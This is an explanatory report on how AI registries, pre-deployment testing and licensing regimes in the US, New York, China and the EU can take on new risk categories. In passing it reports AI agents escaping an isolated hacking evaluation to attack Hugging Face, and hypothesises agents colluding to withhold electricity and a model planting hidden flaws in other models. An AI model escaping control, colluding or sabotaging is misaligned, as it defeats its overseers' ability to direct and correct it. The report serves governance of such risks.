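# Can AI model registration and pre-deployment testing take on new risks over time?

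## What do registration, licensing and pre-deployment testing do, and what does adding a risk category mean?

Governments oversee the most advanced AI models, or propose to, mainly through registration, pre-deployment testing and licensing. Registration is a duty to give an authority specified information about a model or its developer, without needing approval. Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before users get access to it. Licensing forbids starting or continuing an activity without an authority's permission. All three apply mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them.

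The European Union and California already have rules for such models. The US Congress still had only competing bills on 18 November 2026, when the law firm Crowell & Moring published its survey of them, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any regime has to specify which dangers it covers. A risk category is a named kind of harm, such as biological misuse, that someone must assess, test for or reduce. Because capabilities change from year to year, a list of risk categories that was complete when the legislature voted may later miss some risks.

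Much of this design goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a paper by a group from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. The paper proposed processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and enforcement ranging from fines to licences. The group wanted licensing only for the highest-risk activities and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that acting too early could lead to "ossification", a problem that occupies regulators now, and that technically informed bodies would therefore have to update the requirements regularly.

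### What an authority learns and what it can stop

An authority learns from a register that a model exists, who built it and whatever else the form requires. It can fine a developer who fails to file, but it cannot hold back a model whose developer has filed correctly. The case for registration is that a regulator who does not understand an industry will regulate the wrong things, which is why Anderljung and colleagues put "visibility" ahead of enforcement. "Registration" can also mean something much closer to licensing. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must "register", but they must also follow handling rules, undergo security checks and admit inspectors.

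Testing provides different information, about what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. How much of it reaches the authority depends on who runs the tests and who sees the results. A test does not by itself prevent a release. In 2025, several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A law that required only testing would have produced the same worrying result and let the developer decide how to respond.

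A licensing requirement prohibits an activity until the regulator permits it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal modelled on aircraft certification, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The regulator can also learn more this way, because the applicant needs approval and so has a reason to answer questions.

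Some current American proposals fit none of these categories. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying an October 2026 report by Politico, describes a draft by the AI developer Anthropic that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue the order directly. Under these emergency powers, a model can be released unless the government acts in time and can show the danger, whereas a licensing system holds the model back until the government is satisfied. This difference matters most for new kinds of danger, because showing them takes time.

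Governments can also introduce these instruments in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path on which developers would at first only notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually might need approval before training could start.

### CBRN misuse and loss of control

CBRN misuse is the use of a model to help develop or release chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, someone with a little laboratory training who keeps failing to produce a dangerous pathogen might describe the failure to a model, which works out what probably went wrong. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that current systems can provide this kind of troubleshooting, as well as laboratory instructions and answers to technical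 questions. It also notes substantial uncertainty about how much these systems raise the real risk, because making such weapons remains hard in practice.

Here, a regulator wants to know a model's uplift, which is the extra success a person gains at a task from using the model, compared with other available tools. Anderljung and colleagues insisted on this comparison as early as 2023. A model that repeats instructions already available in a library does not add much danger.

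Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control and nobody can readily correct or stop it. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

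Whether the July attack was a loss of control depends on the definition. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) counts it as one, using the term for systems that act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The attack probably does not meet that definition, since the agents did not put themselves permanently beyond OpenAI's control. Regulators already have incidents to investigate under the wider definition, but under the narrower one the risk is still hypothetical, and experts disagree about its likelihood and severity.

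### Five parts that change separately

A regime has five parts: what it covers, which risks it names, its tests and thresholds, when the duty begins, and what happens after a bad result. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, so adding a risk to the named list does not necessarily change the rest of the regime.

Coverage determines which developers and models fall under the regime, usually by a threshold of training compute, revenue or spending. It can change without any change to the law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a fixed threshold covers more models as the frontier advances, and eventually reaches small firms that may be unable to comply. It proposes regulating firms rather than models, partly because developers now update their models almost weekly. A fixed compute threshold can also miss dangerous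 models, because better data and algorithms can produce a highly capable model with less compute. Some dangerous models were always far below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues mention a narrow drug-discovery system that proposed over 40,000 toxic molecules when researchers set it to look for them, but their definition of frontier AI excludes narrow systems, which they leave to more targeted rules.

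A statute can name risks in a closed list, which only the legislature can extend, or in an open definition, which describes harm in general terms and can cover risks nobody has yet named. Anthropic's draft, as CNA reports it, uses a closed list. The government could block a model only over a biological weapon, an escape from the developer's controls or a cyberattack, and only if the foreseeable, imminent harm exceeded a billion dollars or 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under that wording, the government could not block a model for helping someone make a chemical weapon, no matter how many people it endangered.

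The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, combines a closed list of risks with an open definition. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four specified risks and are also expected to identify others. Developers can know exactly which risks a closed list covers, but an open definition is less certain, and an authority that relies on it may have to argue that it covers a new danger.

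Tests and thresholds turn a named risk into something a developer can pass or fail, so their wording matters a great deal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, rates the chemical weapons risk as "Limited" because Beam's chemical knowledge is comparable to that of other models whose weights anyone can download. If every developer compares its model with those already available, models can become more dangerous over time while each new one passes. The report assesses loss of control by looking for material erosion in the ability to audit the model, measure its behaviour before release and intervene in what it does. These are sensible criteria, but the developer decides what counts as "material".

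The duty can begin at training, internal use or release. Smith (2024) argued in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that requirements that apply only at release miss earlier risks, such as the theft of a partly secured model from the data centre that trained it. The line between development and deployment is also blurred, because companies use models internally and give them to paid testers well before the public sees them, and some models may never go on sale. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that developers should need authorisation before training begins.

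A bad result can lead to a published notice, a fine, a duty to add safeguards or a ban. In Anthropic's draft, the independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same finding could lead straight to an order covering development and internal use as well as deployment. Many countries have few such powers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for "risk mitigation, permission constraints, and deployment control". The assessment will miss powers that governments do not disclose, but the gap is large.

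A regime can be flexible in one of these parts and rigid in another, so calling a whole regime "adaptive" is not very informative. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) claims that an approval scheme for AI would "necessarily" have a flexibility that earlier approval regimes lack, and notes that it could delegate rulemaking to executive agencies. But if an agency may rewrite every test and may not add a risk, it can only get better at measuring the dangers the legislature had already identified.

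### A regime that names only cyberattack

Suppose a country has the regime in the middle column below. A developer registers a new model, which does poorly at hacking but turns out to be able to help design pathogens.

| Part | Rule in the invented regime | Must it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above a fixed amount of training compute | No: this model is above the line |
| Named risks | Cyberattack, as a closed list | Yes: the authority has no ground to demand a biological test |
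| Tests and thresholds | Success rate at hacking tasks in a simulated network | Yes: the score carries no information about pathogens |
| Start of the duty | Thirty days before release | No: the main danger comes from users after release |
| Consequence | The authority may refuse release after failure in any required test | No: the power covers a new test as soon as someone adds one |

As things stand, the developer registers the model, passes the test and releases it lawfully. The authority may know about the pathogen problem and still have no power to act on it.

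Adding a risk category requires a change to the closed list, which only the legislature can make, and a new test, which scientists have to develop. The test has to measure how much the model adds to what a person could do without it, and legislation can do little to speed up that work. If the legislature had instead written an open definition, such as "serious harm to public safety", the authority could demand a biological test immediately, but it would still have to wait for scientists to develop a good one.

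The three "no" answers could easily change. If the capability appeared in a small specialised biology model trained on far less compute, coverage would also have to change. The answer in the last row depends on how the law is worded. If the law allowed refusal only after a model failed "the cyber test", the authority could add the new risk and its test but could not refuse a model for failing that test.

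Loss of control would expose other gaps in the same regime, so adding it to the list of risks would achieve very little by itself. An agent that escapes during the company's own trials does its damage before the thirty days begin, and a power to refuse release doesn't help with a system the developer never meant to release. The duty would have to start earlier, and the authority would need some power over internal use.

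### What the current lists leave open

Most lists now in force or proposed already name these two dangers, at least in part. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that rules for frontier models generally address CBRN weapons, cyberattack, mass persuasion and loss of control, which are largely the same dangers that Anderljung and colleagues identified in 2023. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) examined how loss of control appears in California's frontier AI law, a Senate bill and the EU's Code.

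Naming a risk gives only limited protection, however. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither the Californian law nor the Code defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight. Whether the duties and tests for CBRN misuse and loss of control work is therefore an open question. For a risk not yet on any list, the question is how it would be added and who would have the power to add it.

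## What can a model registry do about a risk nobody listed?

An AI model registry does not have to name any risks, so it might help with a danger nobody has foreseen. How much it helps depends on what developers have to file and whether anyone has looked for the danger.

### Two proposals

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wanted governments to register every large generative model above a threshold set near or slightly above GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that spring. Developers would tell a secure government office about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model itself or the data files. In the United States, the office could sit in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. Hadfield and her colleagues thought that existing laws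 on export controls and sensitive information might allow registration to begin before Congress acted.

The filings would be confidential, unlike those under the EU's draft AI Act, which would have had developers enter details of their models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues also wanted to make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so that customers would ask developers for proof of registration. A developer that filed deceptively could lose its registration and then have no legal market for its model. That gives the scheme some of the force of licensing, although the office would never judge whether a model was safe.

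McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in much more detail, with Hadfield as a co-author. Developers would file before public release and check their entries twice a year. An entry would cover:

- the company, and whether outsiders can download the model;
- the model's size, architecture, training data and training compute;
- the hardware, and the security around the model's key components;
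- the model's functions, and how the developer monitors it after release;
- the method and results of any evaluations the developer has run.

Governments would keep sensitive entries confidential and fine developers a percentage of annual turnover for failing to comply. The paper excludes licensing and mandatory standards from the registry because safety tests and practices were still too immature in 2024 for a regulator to enforce them with confidence.

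Both papers expect other rules to follow registration. Hadfield and colleagues describe it as a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need, and say it lets governments act "if and when systemic effects are discovered". McKernon and colleagues imagine a regulator sorting models by characteristics such as biological ability, then requiring outside evaluations, incident reports, restricted access or even a mandatory off switch, depending on the class. They insist that the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but these possible duties may still worry developers.

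### Following a new danger through the register

Suppose a university group finds that one company's coding model can plant hidden flaws in other AI models it helps build, and no law mentions this danger.

The authority first uses the register to look up which developers have models of similar size and training. It has a contact at each company, so it can write to all of them the same day. Without a register, it would have to rely on whatever companies had chosen to disclose, which Hadfield and colleagues complained about in 2023. If the legislature later creates a duty to guard against the danger, the authority will also know who has to comply.

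Next, the authority adds a question to the form, which is easy if the statute lets the authority decide what the form contains. McKernon and colleagues expected such changes and recommended a regular review, perhaps every year or two, to bring in new standards.

When a registry asks about a new problem, most developers may truthfully answer that they have not tested for it. Hadfield and colleagues asked only for *known* capabilities, and McKernon and colleagues asked for the results of evaluations that the developer had already conducted. Neither scheme requires developers to run new evaluations. Hadfield and colleagues stressed that large models have emergent capabilities and that nobody is sure what the models can do. That is a good reason to find out more, but developers who don't know what their models can do are unlikely to supply the answer on a form.

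The blank answers at least show which companies have not looked, and the entries on training data and architecture might help researchers guess which other models share the weakness. But the authority still cannot tell how serious the danger is, or whether it exists outside the one model the university group studied. To find out, it needs a test, and either the power to order developers to run it or access to the models so that someone else can.

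McKernon and colleagues' rules for updates make the problem slightly worse. To spare developers paperwork, the rules would require a full new submission mainly when a version exceeds its predecessors by about 20% in size, compute, training data or a measured dangerous capability. Their examples of such capabilities are CBRN information, deepfakes, autonomous replication and cyberwarfare. A version of the same size with some other new dangerous ability could enter the register as just a new name. If the developer noticed the ability, it would have to correct the entry at the next twice-yearly check.

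### What a compute threshold leaves out

Many models would never be registered. McKernon and colleagues suggested registering a model if its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) or at least 10^14 tokens (fragments of text or other data), or if it had at least 10^12 parameters active while running. They suggested a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for small specialised models that were trained mainly on data about certain high-risk areas or shown to make harm in those areas easier. The areas were nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattack, and autonomous replication and self-improvement.

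This lower threshold would catch many specialised biology models, but it works only for areas on the list. A specialised model trained with 10^24 operations whose danger lies in an unlisted area stays out of the register until someone amends the criteria. For small models, then, the register needs a list of risks, although it was supposed to be useful without one. McKernon and colleagues accept that governments would have to keep adjusting all these criteria.

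The timing of registration leaves another gap. The paper acknowledges that a model could do harm before release, "through loss of control during testing" for example, and notes that American regulators register pesticides before manufacture and drugs before clinical trials. It still recommends registration at release, because earlier oversight would need far more government infrastructure and more cooperation from developers. That choice was defensible in 2024, but it looks worse after the Hugging Face attack, because a register that begins at release may hold nothing about a model still in testing.

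### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly required developers to report earlier. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to McKernon and colleagues, developers of qualifying models with dual-use capabilities had to report current and planned training, the security around it, who owned the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of relevant red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

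In theory, the government would have learned about a dangerous model before it existed and seen at least some test results. But McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that no existing model had reached the general threshold. That month the Commerce Department set out plans for quarterly reports, which would also cover what developers expected to do in the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly filing would add too little to justify the burden.

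President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Because it was an executive order, the government could begin collecting reports without waiting for Congress, and the next president could end the collection just as quickly.

### New York registers companies

New York has written a registration duty into law with its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, runs the register and has had little time to prepare. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the hire only on 21 September.

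The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide written after 17 November, confirms that the portal is running and that large frontier developers must register by 1 January. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as companies that develop general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

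*Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the registration section of the statute as published by the New York State Senate, requires a company to give its names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The statute's list of required contents includes nothing about what the company's models can do.

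Companies must renew the statement every two years, when a model changes hands, or when the reported information changes materially. So if its owners, offices and contacts stayed the same, a company could train a far more capable model and have nothing in that statutory list to update. A start-up with a model above the compute threshold and revenue below $500 million does not have to register, although it must still publish basic transparency reports and report serious incidents.

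No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file, so the requirement covers training as well as release. But the office does not approve anything, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The state can also claim unpaid contributions to the office's costs. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce registration.

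The office learns more about risk through the Act's other duties. Large developers must send it a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, whereas the office publishes the list of registered developers, without their contact details. The quarterly summaries could reveal a problem well before release, but they cover only catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, and only where the developer has assessed it.

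The office could probably ask about a new danger without going back to the legislature. The registration section requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and the next section, *Rulemaking authority* (2026) in the New York State Senate's text, lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Together these look broad enough for the office to ask every registered company whether it has tested for a particular problem, but neither section says that the office may order the test. From 2028 the office will also publish an annual report in which it can recommend changes to the Act, but the legislature would have to pass them.

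New York has set up another body that might supply the missing evidence, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. It will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using a publicly and privately funded computing facility, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. If they suspected a new danger in a released model, they could study it without waiting for a change to the Act. Engadget points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models. The centre can use the register to find out which company to contact about such a model, but the register doesn't give it the right to examine the model.

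### China's filing system includes a test

China combines filing with an assessment of the service. McKernon and colleagues trace its register to 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the government expanded in 2022 and 2023. Providers had to submit basic facts and a self-assessment within ten days of publication if their algorithms generated new content or could influence public opinion or mobilise people. McKernon and colleagues say the main purpose is to manage generative AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption.

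In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, which require a security assessment and a filing from providers whose public services could have such effects. The Measures do not cover companies that use a model only internally. A provider files through the Administration's provincial branch, and in practice it cannot open the service to the public until the authorities accept the filing. Filing in China is therefore more like licensing than registration in New York is.

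The Measures leave the detailed list of risks to a technical document. The national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specialised services, such as accuracy in medical information. The provider, or an outside assessor it hires, builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The main test of a model's answers uses at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

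A standards committee writes this list, so adding a thirty-second risk would not require a new law. The committee has already reworked the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. That revision kept the same five groups of risks, so the list has changed little so far.

The 2024 document covers CBRN misuse and loss of control only as general guidance. It advises providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and for the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons. It sets no questions or pass marks for these risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, discusses both dangers at greater length, but it is not binding either. Neither danger became a separate category in the list of tested risks when the national standard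 took effect.

The committee could add CBRN misuse fairly easily, at least in a crude form, by writing questions that a model ought to refuse. Loss of control would need a different kind of test as well as a new entry in the list, because a model's answers to a thousand questions reveal little about what it would do as an agent with tools and hours of unsupervised work.

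## How can the European Union add a risk without amending the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of advanced models to deal with "systemic risk", which it defines in general terms rather than with a closed list. A new danger that fits the definition is therefore covered without an amendment. Several of the largest developers have also signed the Code of Practice, which sets out how to look for risks beyond the four it names. The companies look for these risks themselves, so a lot depends on how well the authorities can check their work. This information is current as of early December 2026.

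### What counts as a systemic risk, and for which models

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces this definition next to the duties that depend on it.

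The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers almost any serious harm, but only if the harm comes from a model with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a cheap old model could do the same damage, a developer can argue that the risk is not systemic.

The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of New York's figure. *Article 52*, from the same source, requires the developer to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* that include the number of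 parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A fixed compute threshold is therefore less of a problem here than in the registers that rely on one. These rules would still not cover a narrow biology model, because they apply only to general-purpose models.

### What binds everyone and what binds signatories

Every provider of a model with systemic risk has the same duties, whether or not it has signed anything. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It must also protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

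The duty to assess and mitigate possible risks is the one that can cover new risks. It applies to risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use, and the word "possible" means that a provider cannot wait for someone to be harmed before acting.

Following the Code is one way to show compliance with these duties, at least until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

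A company that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the Code's, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code's list of four risks binds only signatories, but a non-signatory that ignored one of them would probably have to explain why the Act's definition of systemic risk didn't cover it.

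### How a signatory looks for a fifth risk

The Code names four risks: CBRN misuse, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full wording on loss of control, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording does not require the loss to be permanent, so it could apply to an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

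Besides assessing these four, signatories must compile "a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". They start from the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition. The Code's examples include major accidents, harm to economic security or non-human welfare, and the concentration of power.

Suppose that power companies across Europe use agents built on one model to bid in electricity markets, and the agents start withholding supply together to push up prices. None of the four named risks clearly covers this. The developer ought to come across the danger anyway, because the Code tells it where to look:

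- research papers, forecasts, incident databases and interviews with experts;
- what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses;
- relevant information from the AI Office, from the Act's scientific panel or from other initiatives that the Office has endorsed.

The Code also lists features of models that can give rise to systemic risk, and one of them is "colluding" with other AI systems.

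The developer then has to decide whether the risk is systemic, using three essential tests that the Code takes from the Act. The impact on the European market is easy to show in this case, and so is the spread, since many firms use the same model. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If simple pricing software could collude just as well, the developer could decide that the risk is not systemic and do nothing further under this part of the Code. The developer also considers other characteristics, such as how fast the harm would happen and whether anyone could reverse it, but these cannot replace the three tests.

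Signatories have agreed to interpret doubtful points in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm would be. They have also accepted that the precautionary principle matters where the scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. The AI Office could cite both statements against a company that resolved every doubt in its own favour.

Once a developer accepts that a risk is systemic, it must treat the risk almost exactly like the four named risks. It writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluates the model, including with open-ended tests meant to find unexpected behaviour, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, and restrict, withhold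 or withdraw the model as necessary, before assessing the risk again.

For the four named risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For a risk it has found itself, it may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This exception is sensible because nobody may know yet how to measure a new danger, but it means the newest risks can have the vaguest criteria.

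Signatories send the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time they release the model. For its most capable models, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must revise the report sooner if a serious incident or a change in the model undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. Reports could therefore cover a newly discovered danger within months, without any change to the Code or the Act.

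### Who can change the rules, and how fast

Public authorities can also alter parts of the system themselves. Only some of these changes concern the risks.

| Change | Who makes it | Time needed | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New definition of systemic risk | European Parliament and Council | About a year, going by the 2026 Omnibus | None |
| New compute threshold, or new criteria for designating models | Commission, by delegated act | Drafting, then three months for objections, which Parliament or Council can extend by three | None reported |
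| Fifth named risk in the Code | AI Office, with the companies that agree to sign | First review due by about July 2027, or earlier if the Office chooses | None reported |
| Guidance on what the rules mean | Commission | No vote needed | Guidelines on which companies and models the rules cover |
| Alert about a model | Scientific panel | No fixed period | None reported |

Delegated acts are binding, but under these articles they change which models the rules cover, not the definition of systemic risk. EU treaty law also bars the Commission from using them to change an essential element of the Act. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission to update the threshold. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. The Commission's online copy of Article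 51 still listed 10^25 as the threshold on 23 November 2026, but that copy includes amendments only up to 27 July.

Adding a fifth named risk to the Code would be more direct. The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years and may propose a faster procedure, according to the European Commission. But it can only invite signatories to sign the new version, and they may withdraw at any time. A company that withdrew would have to show by other means that it met the Act's requirements. The Code's chairs had asked for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

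An informal warning is probably quicker than any of these. Signatories must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, so if the Office published a notice about colluding agents, every signatory would have to consider it when next compiling its list. A company could still conclude that the risk did not arise from its own model, but it would have to tell the Office how it had searched.

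The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also press the Office to act by sending it a "qualified alert". Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024) allows an alert when a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires at least a simple majority of the panel to agree. The Commission may then use its investigative powers. An alert is about a particular model, so it would work well for one developer's colluding agents but less well for a general worry about the technology's direction.

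### The ban that needed a new law

In 2026 the EU amended the Act itself, which took much longer. Article 5 lists the practices that the Act prohibits, and only legislation can extend that list. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

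The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Member states' ambassadors confirmed a compromise text on 13 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the Council's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The process took a little over a year from proposal to application, and the definition of systemic risk stayed the same throughout.

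In 2025, the Code already included both kinds of material among the example risks that signatories should draw on when compiling their lists. The legislature still needed a ban because the Code asks only a small number of companies to consider whether their most advanced models pose such a risk. A cheap "nudification" app doesn't have to use an advanced model, and its maker probably doesn't know about the Code.

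The ban covers anyone who sells a system intended to make such images, anyone whose system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards, and anyone who deliberately uses a system to make them. The open definition lets the EU quickly require new assessments from frontier developers, but the Commission could not have used it to impose such duties on companies outside the systemic-risk rules. A prohibition that applies to everyone else requires a new law.

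### Enforcement since August

The duties on model developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. On 24 August it sent requests for information. By 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48. The outlet notes that such a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

The Commission wanted to know what safety measures the companies had, how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. The taskforce of the Code's signatories had already discussed monitoring in July.

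The summer's incidents led to more specific questions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, convened the scientific panel on 9 October and spoke about agents that had escaped their developers' control. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press.

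In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Some lawyers think these rules apply only to models already on the market, and the agents that carried out the attack were in a test. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told reporters the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they became applicable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that view, the authorities could act only after the developer had lost control of the model.

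Article 55 of the Act gives the Commission some support for going further, because it expressly mentions risks from development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the attacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but the Act has exemptions for research. A company could therefore still argue that the law did not apply when its agents escaped, even though loss of control is on the Code's list.

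### Can the AI Office notice what a company leaves out?

Under the Code, a company decides which further risks its model might pose, whether they are systemic and how much risk is acceptable. Each of these decisions can delay or prevent a profitable release, so the company has a reason to identify few additional risks. Its competitors have the same reason, so its short list will look normal beside theirs.

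The AI Office can check how signatories searched for further risks. They must give it their Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require. The report must explain the search and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more. Signatories must also normally involve independent evaluators and give outside researchers access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. If a report is unconvincing, the Commission can demand information and evaluate the model itself. The Act also allows it to ask a developer to restrict or recall a model.

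These powers are quite strong against a company that has found a danger and played it down. An investigator could compare the report with the company's test results and ask why a risk was missing. They are weaker against a danger that neither the company nor the Office has thought of, because the Office has to know what to ask about. Virkkunen told ECO that companies sometimes do not know what their agents have been doing.

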